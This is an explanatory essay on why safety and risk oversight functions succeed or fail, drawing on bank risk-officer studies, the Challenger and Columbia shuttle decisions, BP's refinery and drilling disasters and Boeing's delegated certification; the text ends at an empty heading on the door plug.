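Ellul and Yerramilli measured *tail risk*, the danger of very large losses, by averaging the losses on each bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. The average was 4.7 per cent a day. From 1995 to 2010, tail risk was between 5.4 and 13.2 per cent lower, depending on the method, when a bank's index had been one standard deviation higher the year before. That would reduce the average loss on a bad day to between 4.4 and 4.1 per cent. The larger estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any fixed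 difference in culture between banks.

Banks with stronger risk functions before the crisis also had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher on the index went with 10.6 per cent lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these crisis effects. They also found that stronger functions seemed to go with smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities, but that result disappeared once they allowed for such holdings rising disproportionately with a bank's size.

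### How both findings can hold

The two studies measure different outcomes. A bank can hold more swaps and still lose less on its worst days if the swaps offset other risks. Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant relationship in the crisis years between their index of risk-function strength and the amount of derivatives that banks held for trading. Their result therefore does not contradict a rise in derivatives at banks with risk officers.

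The two studies also measure oversight differently. One compares banks with and without a chief risk officer, while the other focuses mostly on rank, pay and the board. Pernell and colleagues describe officers whom banks had promoted to the top of the company, so the studies don't show that token risk officers do harm and powerful ones do good. If their first explanation is right, giving such an officer more power would lead to more derivatives.

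The board may be part of the answer. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's risk committee, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the committee. Experienced directors who met often may have curbed the most dangerous exposures while risk officers went on promoting derivatives. This explanation is a guess, and the evidence for it is mixed. Over the full period, when each bank was compared with itself over time, neither part of the index was significantly related to tail risk by itself.

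Reverse causation could distort both studies, because banks choose their own risk functions. Ellul and Yerramilli describe two ways in which this could happen.

| What may be happening | Effect on the finding that risk officers go with more derivatives | Effect on the finding that strong risk functions go with lower tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that plan to take more risk build up risk management first | Risk officers look more harmful than they are | Part of the benefit stays hidden |
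| Cautious banks take less risk and also build stronger risk functions | Part of the harm stays hidden | Strong functions look more useful than they are |

There is some evidence for each. Banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk functions, which fits the first row. The contrast with futures and forwards does not rule this out, because a bank that planned to move into credit derivatives might want a risk officer for that purpose. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions for the next decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli take this as a sign that some banks have a bolder culture, which fits the second row.

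They tried to address the problem by looking at how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. Those changes help to predict a bank's own index in later years but do not reflect its own appetite for risk. A stronger risk function still went with lower tail risk. This method works only if the other banks' changes affected a bank's later risk solely through its risk function, which is uncertain because banks of similar size may have had similar businesses and faced the same pressures.

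### What happened when the law forced banks to comply

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed American financial regulation after the crisis, provides a different test. The act and its rules required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared large banks that had to add these functions with large banks that already had them. Changes that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis, should cancel out in this comparison.

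Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Risk fell after the act in both groups, but adding a risk committee made no detectable difference. Adding a chief risk officer seemed to raise risk by 23 per cent of the typical level, but only four banks had to add one, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Risk had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had these bodies, so it had further to fall afterwards, which makes the other banks look worse by comparison.

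They later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 tests, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). Three per cent of the tests showed significantly lower risk, 14 per cent showed significantly higher risk and 83 per cent showed no significant change. If the requirement had no effect, chance would produce about 2.5 per cent in each direction at the usual threshold for significance. Lower risk therefore appeared about as often as chance would predict. Higher risk appeared more often than that, but the tests overlap heavily, so one quirk in the data could account for many of those results.

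This is what Meyer and Rowan would expect of a structure that banks adopt to satisfy outsiders, but there are other possible explanations. Closer attention to risk may have led some banks to take less and others to take more, leaving the average unchanged. The banks that had managed without a risk committee may also have been those that needed one least. The study also found that adding a risk committee that stood alone, had an independent chair and met at least quarterly made no detectable difference to share-price swings. But it did not test the risk officer's rank and pay or the directors' experience in finance, so it does little to weaken Ellul and Yerramilli's result about the strength of the whole risk function.

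Whether a bank had a chief risk officer also depends on the definition. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only executives with "risk" in their title, while Ellul and Yerramilli also accepted equivalents, such as a chief credit officer with responsibility for the whole bank. By the broader definition, every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, the year of the crash. A regulator who checked only whether the post existed could not have told which banks in that sample were in danger.

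### Outside approval of software changes

The evidence on change approval boards is weaker, although such boards are closer to the invented bank's. DORA's surveys ask people who work in software about their team's approval process and four measures of its performance:

- how often the team releases software;
- how long a finished change takes to reach users;
- how long the team needs to restore service after a failure;
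- what share of its changes cause a failure that needs fixing.

Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team did worse on the first three measures and about the same as other teams on the fourth. In the 2019 survey, respondents with a heavy formal process were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. If boards caught many faults, one would expect the delay to come with a lower failure rate.

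The same survey respondent usually reports both the process and the results. An engineer who resents the board may remember its delays better than the faults it caught, and one who is proud of a fast team may forget some failures. Many respondents give rough ranges from memory, and people choose whether to take part. The FCA's figures on approvals and incidents avoid some of these problems because the firms supplied them, though firms may differ in what they record as an incident.

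The failure rate may also hide a benefit of review, because teams that face slow approval release their changes in batches. If each change has a 2 per cent chance of causing a failure, a team that releases changes one at a time will see 2 per cent of its releases fail, but about 18 per cent will fail if it releases them in batches of ten. If two teams report the same failure rate per release, the one with larger batches must therefore have fewer faults in each change, and review by its board might be part of the reason. It is hard to know how much this affects the results, because respondents may count either changes or releases.

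A large firm could test whether its board prevents failures by letting a random half of its minor changes skip the board, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the incidents recorded for each half. If the counts were equal, the firm would know that the board was not preventing failures in minor changes, though it might still keep the board to satisfy its customers.

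## Why did engineers' objections fail to stop two space shuttle flights?

A bank can test a review by letting a random half of its minor software changes skip it. Nobody can do that with crewed space launches, so the best evidence about them comes from investigators who reconstructed single decisions in detail. NASA, the American space agency, lost the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, each with seven people aboard. Before each loss, engineers had told managers they were worried about the fault that destroyed the vehicle.

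### The night before Challenger's launch

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through one of the joints, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from most of the main participants in a long telephone conference held the evening before the launch. Authority over the launch was divided among them as follows.

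| Who | Decision right | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | None: they advised their own managers | Opposed the launch |
| Four Thiokol vice presidents | The company's recommendation to NASA | Reversed the company's recommendation against launching |
| Marshall's managers, Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz | Whether the boosters were ready, and whether to report a problem upwards | Accepted the new recommendation and kept the dispute to themselves |
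| The shuttle programme's managers, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore | Whether to launch | Launched without hearing of the dispute |

The forecast for the night was far below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. In a first call at 5.45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Reinartz's deputy took this as a recommendation to delay and advised him to warn Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions and did not warn Aldrich.

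The main call began at 8.45. Thiokol's engineers explained that on the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past the first seal and blackened the grease behind it. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, the vice president who signed the company's launch certificates, said he could not recommend a launch either.

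George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Marshall's director later testified that he could not recall the centre ever knowingly overriding a contractor on such a question. In practice, the engineers' objection was therefore enough to stop the launch for as long as Thiokol stood by it.

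Mulloy then argued that the engineers' data did not change the existing case for flying. He also complained that they were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that it might force NASA to wait until April. The engineers had asked for a delay that might have lasted only hours, but their reason applied to every cold day, so accepting it seemed likely to cause much longer delays.

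Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again, but both stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four vice presidents then made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

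Some people on the call disagreed. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, Marshall engineer Ben Powers had told his boss that he fully supported Thiokol's original position. His boss did not pass this on to Hardy, and Powers felt he could not go over his boss's head. In Florida, Thiokol's Allan McDonald kept arguing for a delay after the call, until NASA's managers told him it was not his concern.

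At about 11.30 Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-ring question belonged to his own level of management and had been resolved there. By then the engineers' company had withdrawn the objection, so no superior had to override it. NASA's safety staff played no part in the decision. The commission found that nobody had thought to invite them.

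### How the burden of proof moved

Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the usual roles had switched. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its engineers felt they had to prove the boosters would fail. Lund said he didn't notice the change until days later. Marshall's managers denied asking for such proof and said they had only tested a weak argument, as they always did. Both accounts may be honest, because hard questions shift the burden of proof onto an objector if everyone expects to go ahead when the answers are inconclusive.

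Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence is consistent with any chance of failure between 1 and 30 per cent. The shuttle stays on the ground if the rule is to launch only when someone shows that the risk is below 2 per cent, but it flies if the rule is to launch unless someone shows that the risk is above 10 per cent. The evidence is the same, so the outcome depends on the rule.

Boisjoly could not, in principle, have proved that the joint would fail, because cold joints do not always fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to him that five similar joints had held that day.

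The engineers could have made a much better case than they did, but nobody at NASA or Thiokol had plotted O-ring trouble against temperature for all the earlier flights. *Power to Explore* reports that three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above had trouble with O-rings in the joints between segments, as did all four flights below 63°F (17°C). If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven troubled ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the dividing line was chosen after the event, but it is far more persuasive than the two flights that the callers argued about. The forecast for launch time, 29°F (−2°C), was also well below the temperature of any earlier flight.

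The quality of an objector's evidence also depends on what the organisation has paid for. Boisjoly said on the call that he had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold O-rings regain their shape. Thiokol had scheduled those tests for January. A programme that is slow to fund tests can therefore leave its critics without data, even if nobody intends it.

An existing temperature limit might have put the burden of proof back on those who wanted to launch. Reinartz believed that NASA had qualified the boosters only for temperatures between 40 and 90°F, and the launch morning would be colder. Mulloy replied that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours in extreme cold. A written limit on the temperature of the O-rings themselves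 would have been much harder to dismiss.

The same thing happened the next morning with different people. Ice had covered much of the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich that it could not assure him the launch was safe. NASA's own engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the vehicle, and Aldrich went ahead. Ice did not cause the accident, and the commission thought Rockwell had been ambiguous. But the commission also observed that NASA appeared to want a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe, rather than that it was safe, so the habit was evidently not confined to Marshall.

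### Rule-breaking or routine?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes discovering that three apparent violations she had picked to study as examples of misconduct all complied with NASA's procedures. She made the discovery in the thirteenth month of her research. She had started with the usual explanation for the accident, that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had knowingly taken a chance and broken their own rules, but she gave it up.

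In 1985, after serious O-ring damage on an April flight, Marshall imposed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Members of the commission concluded that he had ignored the constraint. But according to Vaughan, a constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed record that engineers had done it and accepted the risk.

Her own explanation has three parts. The best known is the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept departures from what a design allows. NASA's engineers would find unexpected O-ring damage, analyse it, and conclude that the joint could tolerate it. When the next flight succeeded, they would judge new damage against what they had already accepted. Many of the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had helped write those assessments, so they were arguing against their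 own earlier conclusions.

After the April 1985 flight, Thiokol concluded that the O-ring seals had stayed within their proven capability, even though they had eroded far more than engineers had predicted. The commission found that the predicted maximum for one type of joint was 0.070 inches on the first O-ring and 0.004 inches on the second, but the actual erosion was 0.171 and 0.032 inches. In January 1986, according to *Power to Explore*, Mulloy reported "No 61–C Flight Anomalies" after a mission on which hot gas had again eroded O-rings. He later explained that erosion no longer counted as an anomaly once NASA expected it.

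Production pressure was also part of the reason. Politicians had cut the shuttle's budget, and NASA had promised frequent flights to keep its funding. Vaughan argues that both engineers and managers came to see trading safety against cost and schedule as a normal part of the job. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster at sea, whereas eroded O-rings had cost it very little.

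The last part is *structural secrecy*, her term for the way an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is without anyone concealing it. At the lowest level of NASA's launch reviews, engineers argued for whole days over thick packs of charts. By the top level, this material had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the doubts. Outside safety reviewers had a similar difficulty because they saw only problems that engineers had already marked as serious.

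The remedy depends on which of these accounts is right. If managers broke the rules, NASA could punish them and enforce the rules better. But if Vaughan is right, an organisation can make the same decision again even when all its staff follow the rules.

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan's account mostly persuasive, but objects that she often infers that people did nothing wrong from the fact that they followed procedure, which assumes what she needs to prove. He adds that she had relatively little access to events inside Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the records suggest. Boisjoly complained to Vaughan that she made the engineers "sound like puppets".

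Some evidence supports the critics. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe with loss of life. Vaughan replies that "catastrophe" was a routine category in NASA's paperwork, which applied to more than 700 parts. That may be so, but in October the head of Thiokol's O-ring team began a memo with the word "HELP!", which was not a routine term. The commission also cites Marshall's failure to tell the programme's managers about launch constraints, as it was required to do. Marshall may have been confused, since NASA's reporting rules were scattered over many documents, but following the waiver procedure does not excuse the failure.

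Vaughan's theory seems to explain the years before the launch better than the half hour in Utah. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. They had a commercial motive. Their contract could pay up to 14 per cent of its value for low costs and timely delivery but at most 1 per cent for safety, though it also carried a large penalty for a lost mission. A month earlier, NASA had also invited rival firms to bid for part of the work. Mason denied that Marshall's comments made much difference to him. Whatever his reasons, Thiokol could in practice veto the launch but had a great deal to lose by doing so, and the engineers who wanted to stop the launch had no say in the company's final decision.

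### The requests for pictures of Columbia

NASA appointed new directors at its main spaceflight centres after 1986, redesigned the boosters and flew 87 more missions before it lost *Columbia*. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Foam had damaged the heat-resistant tiles on the first shuttle flight in 1981. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan explains that engineers had expected some tile damage since the design stage, so they treated foam as a maintenance problem. Engineers had written a series of worried memos about the O-rings, but she found none about foam.

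The launch cameras had no clear view of the impact, so engineers made three requests for the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

The first request for pictures came on the second day of the flight, when the head of the group that studied the launch film asked a shuttle manager in Florida, who later informally approached the Defense Department. The second came from a manager at United Space Alliance, the main shuttle contractor, who asked a senior NASA manager in Houston. That manager also contacted the military, but only to find out what a request would involve. When the chair of the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, heard about these approaches, she asked other managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for pictures. She found nobody who did, and stopped the effort without asking the engineers who were analysing the damage.

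Those engineers belonged to a Debris Assessment Team drawn from NASA and its contractors. Its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed the third request to his own engineering managers instead of the people running the mission. After learning that the orbiter's managers were not seeking outside help, he wrote an angry reply calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers.

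Without pictures, the team had to estimate the damage with a computer model called Crater. According to *NASA Cultures*, the Boeing engineers who used it were unaware of its limitations. The Mission Management Team then heard a short oral summary of their analysis, which conveyed little of their uncertainty. *Columbia* broke up on 1 February as it re-entered the atmosphere. Without pictures, nobody had attempted a repair or rescue. Either would have been difficult, so it is uncertain whether pictures would have saved the crew.

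Nobody with authority over the flight considered the engineers' reasons for wanting pictures and rejected them. The managers who forwarded the first two requests were relaying someone else's concern, and the team whose concern it was had no recognised way to demand pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the team as well led and properly qualified, but with a "fuzzy" charter and little direct connection to the Mission Management Team. The Board considered this lack of connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication. Managers would have had to answer a request from a body with a clear right to make one, but an informal enquiry could lapse when one manager failed to find its source.

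### Who paid the safety staff

Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA's safety organisation was small and lacked independence. The chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of twenty. The commission that investigated the accident found that one staff member spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director whose department developed the hardware.

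The commission recommended a new safety office with "direct authority" throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each spaceflight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director, and the programmes they checked still paid for most of their work. Government auditors criticised this in 1990, and a review team again found the safety organisation too dependent in 1999. By then NASA had also handed much of its safety work to a contractor and dropped tens of thousands of compulsory inspections, which left it with fewer experts of its own.

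NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. The Board concluded that this was not true in practice. It had also expected safety staff to be deeply involved in the Mission Management Team and the Debris Assessment Team, but found that they did not speak up.

The safety office may have stayed silent because it feared that regularly holding up the programme would threaten its next budget. Lost expertise may also have contributed, because it is hard to challenge an analysis that one cannot follow. But the investigators also describe a general belief that foam did not threaten the flight. A safety officer who shared that belief would have had no reason to object, so separate funding would have removed one obstacle without necessarily producing an objection. The investigators mainly recommended an independent technical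 authority, and NASA's later decisions, including the one about the Starliner capsule in 2024, have tested that idea.

### Why an unproved danger loses

The engineers who wanted pictures of *Columbia* were in a worse position than Boisjoly. To get the pictures, they had to prove they needed them by showing that the wing was probably damaged, which they could not do without the pictures. The programme's managers did not have to show that the wing was intact. They could rely on the record of more than a hundred earlier flights, none of which had been brought down by foam.

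NASA did act on some objections. Vaughan points out that it had already postponed *Challenger* three times, and that the booster engineers who opposed the launch had earlier obtained a two-month delay to a different launch. NASA also grounded the shuttle for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. The objections that failed concerned dangers that were serious but hard to measure. When objectors have to prove the danger, people are less protected from poorly understood dangers than from well understood ones, even though poor understanding is itself a reason for caution.

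An organisation can require anyone who wants to operate outside tested conditions to show that it is safe. Thiokol's engineers were asking for something like this. They said that no shuttle had ever flown in weather as cold as 29°F, but did not claim to know that the joint would fail. Requiring proof of safety for everything would not work. The shuttle had about 60,000 components with recorded ways of failing, and NASA could never have proved all of them safe, so the shuttle would never have flown.

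## Why do safety departments lose to the managers who run the plant or the product?

NASA's safety staff got most of their money from the programmes they checked, but a manager can weaken a safety department in other ways. At the bank, the head of payments can weaken her review board in at least four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Mechanism | How it would weaken the bank's review board | What would remove it |
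|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The board's concerns reach the directors only through the head of payments | A direct line to someone above her |
| Budget | She pays for the board's tests, so she can limit how many it runs | Money that she does not control |
| Career dependence | She sets the reviewers' pay and decides who gets promoted | An appraisal by somebody else |
| Measures that reward output | Her own bonus depends on dates and costs, which gives her a reason to override a sound objection | A bonus that also depends on whether safeguards work |

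Rewards for output influence the manager rather than the reviewers, so they can do harm even when the safety department is fully independent. All four mechanisms appear in the accidents at BP and Boeing, usually several at once.

### Who the safety staff at Texas City worked for

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance and overfilled one of its towers. A gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed. Flammable liquid spilled from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling vehicle probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traced the accident to how BP organised, funded and rewarded safety.

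It was a failure of *process safety*, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous substances. *Personal safety* covers falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker at a time.

Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery until it merged with BP, had a central process safety group under a senior vice president. After the merger, BP saved money by dismantling the group and left most of its work to the individual refineries. At Texas City, a manager and four coordinators oversaw 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year, or six to eight a week for each of them, on top of hazard studies and audits. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, the process safety manager had no reporting link to BP's vice president for health and safety, whose office wrote standards but did not check whether the refineries met them.

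Bad news tended not to reach BP's top managers through the official reporting line. Three people died in accidents at Texas City in 2004, but the refining division's annual risk report to BP's chief executive did not mention the deaths. Warnings did reach senior people by other routes. In 2002, executives in London saw a study that warned of a possible major accident, after more than 80 leaks of oil and gas in two years. In September 2004, a presentation to the leaders of BP's refining business classed Texas City as high risk. A better reporting line would have helped, but senior people already knew enough to act.

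The budget mattered at least as much. In 1999 BP's chief executive told its businesses to cut cash costs by 25 per cent. The head of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45 per cent in a year. In late 2004, after the three deaths, BP's refining executives asked for another 25 per cent cut. The head of the Texas City refinery objected and won back less than half of it. Here the plant's own manager argued for safety spending and lost to the executives above him, so having the safety staff report to someone else would not have changed the result.

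The cuts also affected which safeguards the refinery chose. In July 2004, its managers told a senior executive that they were relying on "more people-dependent and operational controls" instead of buying new hardware. They acknowledged that this saved capital but could increase risk. They were deliberately choosing safeguards that rank lower in the hierarchy of controls, which places built-in measures above rules and training.

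BP also appointed an outside panel, chaired by the former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, was more cautious about the role of money than the federal investigators. It lacked the information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs, but it found that BP had not always provided adequate resources. It also found that staff at Cherry Point, in Washington state, worked in an open and trusting environment, while those at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not. All five refineries had the same owner and the same decentralised system, so local leadership evidently mattered too. But the panel found serious departures from safe practice at all five.

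### Why low injury rates hid the danger of explosion

The bonus scheme at Texas City weighted cost at 50 per cent and safety at 10 per cent. In 2003 and 2004 its only safety measure was the *recordable injury rate*, the number of injuries and illnesses, excluding deaths, per 100 full-time workers in a year.

Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers cuts its injuries from 30 a year to 15 by enforcing the use of gloves and handrails. Meanwhile, its pipes corrode, and the chance of a major explosion rises from 1 per cent a year to 5 per cent. The refinery still has a 95 per cent chance of getting through the year without an explosion. If it does, its injury rate will have halved and will not reflect the higher risk of an explosion.

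Something like this happened at Texas City. In July 2004 its managers reported their best injury rate ever. But leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told the investigators that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates were improving. The company had the knowledge to avoid this mistake. In 2004 three of its senior process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on earlier accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, in which they warned that injury figures were a poor guide to process safety.

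The process safety group did collect better measures, such as the share of required actions that the refinery completed on time. Managers removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003. On-time completion fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the fall to this change. Since the refinery was also short of money, the new formula may explain only part of the fall. Restoring the measure would also have carried a risk, because maintenance staff could have marked jobs as closed without doing the work.

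Managers also moved on quickly. The Baker Panel counted nine plant managers at Texas City since 1997. A manager who expects to stay about a year is sure to save money by skipping a repair, and has perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of being there when the unit explodes. Consultants who surveyed the refinery just before the accident heard that people found it more acceptable to save on maintenance because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

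BP's main response to the deaths of 2004 was to make workers follow rules. That year, staff recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked, under a programme that did not normally look at equipment or managers' decisions. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied BP's accidents, argues in *Why 'safety cultures' don't work* (2014) that oil companies should stop relying on campaigns to change attitudes on the front line. He wants senior managers to find the warning signs of a catastrophe and deal with them.

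Five years after Texas City, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the rig *Deepwater Horizon*. The explosions and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Executives had flown to the rig that day to give its crew a safety award, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Out of sight, out of mind*, and the explosions came about two hours after the presentation.

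### Should engineers answer to the site or to head office?

Hopkins blames BP's decentralised structure for part of both disasters. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, which he wrote with the engineers Monteiro and Frutuoso e Melo, sets out the argument. An engineer at a BP site worked for the local line manager. If the engineer proposed a safer practice, that manager weighed it against production and cost, and could reject it before any senior engineer had judged it on technical grounds. If engineers answer to more senior engineers at head office, a manager who wants to reject their advice has to argue with someone whose career he does not control.

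As a compromise, many companies give safety staff two bosses. A solid line on the organisation chart connects them to the boss who appoints them, sets their goals and appraises them. A dotted line connects them to someone who can only advise them or ask for information. Monteiro and colleagues argue that the solid-line boss usually prevails, partly because people want that boss's approval as well as the pay.

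At an oil and gas company observed in 2016 and 2017, safety managers reported directly to the head of their production unit and secondarily to head office. Yet when the company wanted to standardise human resources and cut its cost, it made personnel managers report directly to head office. Staff who disliked one safety expert's advice sometimes asked an expert in another department, hoping for a different answer.

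Two of the company's production facilities had each lost the spare pump in a safety system. The first normally had two pumps and needed one, while the second had three and needed two. The first analysed the risk and brought in an expensive temporary backup. The second decided that nothing important had changed and ran for almost two months without extra precautions, until the regulator shut it down. Monteiro and colleagues do not calculate which facility was in more danger, but if each pump had a 5 per cent chance of failing when needed, independently of the others, the first system would fail 5 per cent of the time with its one remaining pump. The second, which needed both of its remaining pumps, would fail 9.75 per cent of the time. The second facility was therefore probably in about twice as much danger, even before the first got its backup.

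Another unit wanted to work on an oil well without burning off the gas that came up, although a company standard required the unit to burn it. Senior engineers at head office had written the standard, but the unit's manager could waive it. His team did a basic hazard analysis and approved the waiver without consulting those engineers. The company had approved three similar waivers within two months. Two hours after work began, the gas caught fire, and the fire severely injured two operators. The only precaution the team had required was continuous monitoring for gas, and nobody did it that day.

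These cases show how local control can go wrong, but not how often. Monteiro and colleagues chose the company because its safety function was highly decentralised, and did not compare it with a centralised one. In a third case, the existing structure led to a good decision. Two senior production managers had asked head office to look for unsafe maintenance practices. When its expert recommended suspending a risky way of removing bolts from pipes under pressure, they agreed, despite the delays. The expert had no power to stop the work, so the outcome depended on the managers wanting to hear about unsafe practices.

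The main objection to a central safety function is that its staff lose touch with the work, as a distant review board does. At Texas City, the consultants found that the people who worked closest to the equipment feared a catastrophe most. Monteiro and colleagues also accept that centralisation can overload the people at the top. In the company they studied, one central expert already had an impossible workload.

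One answer is to leave engineers at the site but have them report to head office. They can then see the plant, though they still depend on the site's managers for information and cooperation. A deeper problem is that head office may have the wrong priorities. BP had decentralised safety, but the orders to cut costs came from London, and the only refinery head known to have defied them used his local independence to do so. Central engineers would have protected Texas City only if they had had enough power at head office to resist those orders.

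### What BP changed after 2010

After Texas City, BP agreed to hire an independent monitor to report to its board for five years on the Baker Panel's recommendations, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel finds dangerous conditions*. But the panel had examined refineries, not drilling operations like the one on *Deepwater Horizon*.

After 2010, BP set up a company-wide Safety and Operational Risk function that reported to the top of the company. BP placed the function's specialists inside the operating businesses, where they answered to the function instead of the local manager and had "defined intervention rights" over technical and operational work. This changed who safety staff reported to and who their careers depended on, and it gave them a right to make decisions that they had not had before.

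Its effect is hard to isolate. BP's annual reports show a large drop in the most serious class of process safety events, from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. This count measures process safety rather than personal injuries. But the figures are self-reported and have no comparison group. BP also sold the Texas City refinery and other plants in those years, and two disasters had given everyone in the company reason to be careful. In 2022 a fire still killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, which BP was then running. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) quotes the report on that accident, which lists Texas City among the incidents that everyone in the chemical industry should know about.

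### Company employees who act for the regulator

Before 2010, BP's safety staff could do little more than advise. Boeing has long had employees with much stronger formal authority, because they act on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some companies to do part of the work. According to the FAA (2026), Boeing's certification unit is an independent group within the company and represents the regulator. Its members can approve designs or issue certificates for finished aircraft, and they can refuse to do so. But Boeing pays them, and since 2009 it has also selected and managed them. Before then, the FAA appointed such employees and they reported directly to it.

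The weaknesses of this arrangement became notorious after two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved new software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The FAA had left much of the work of reviewing this software to Boeing's unit. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known of this change but key certification engineers had not.

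A committee of the House of Representatives, which also investigated the crashes, published the results of a survey that Boeing had carried out among its certification staff in 2016. Of those who responded, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey shows that a legal right to refuse had not made these employees feel safe enough to use it. It does not show that pressure let the faulty design through. Some people did not know how the software had changed, and would have missed the danger even if their jobs had been secure, because nobody had described it to them.

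Boeing later reorganised the unit, including its reporting line. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported that the reorganisation had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate, especially through salaries and the rankings that determine who is laid off first. The panel also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over the company's safety culture, and that employees doubted whether they could report problems without suffering for it.

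### The door plug and the return of authority

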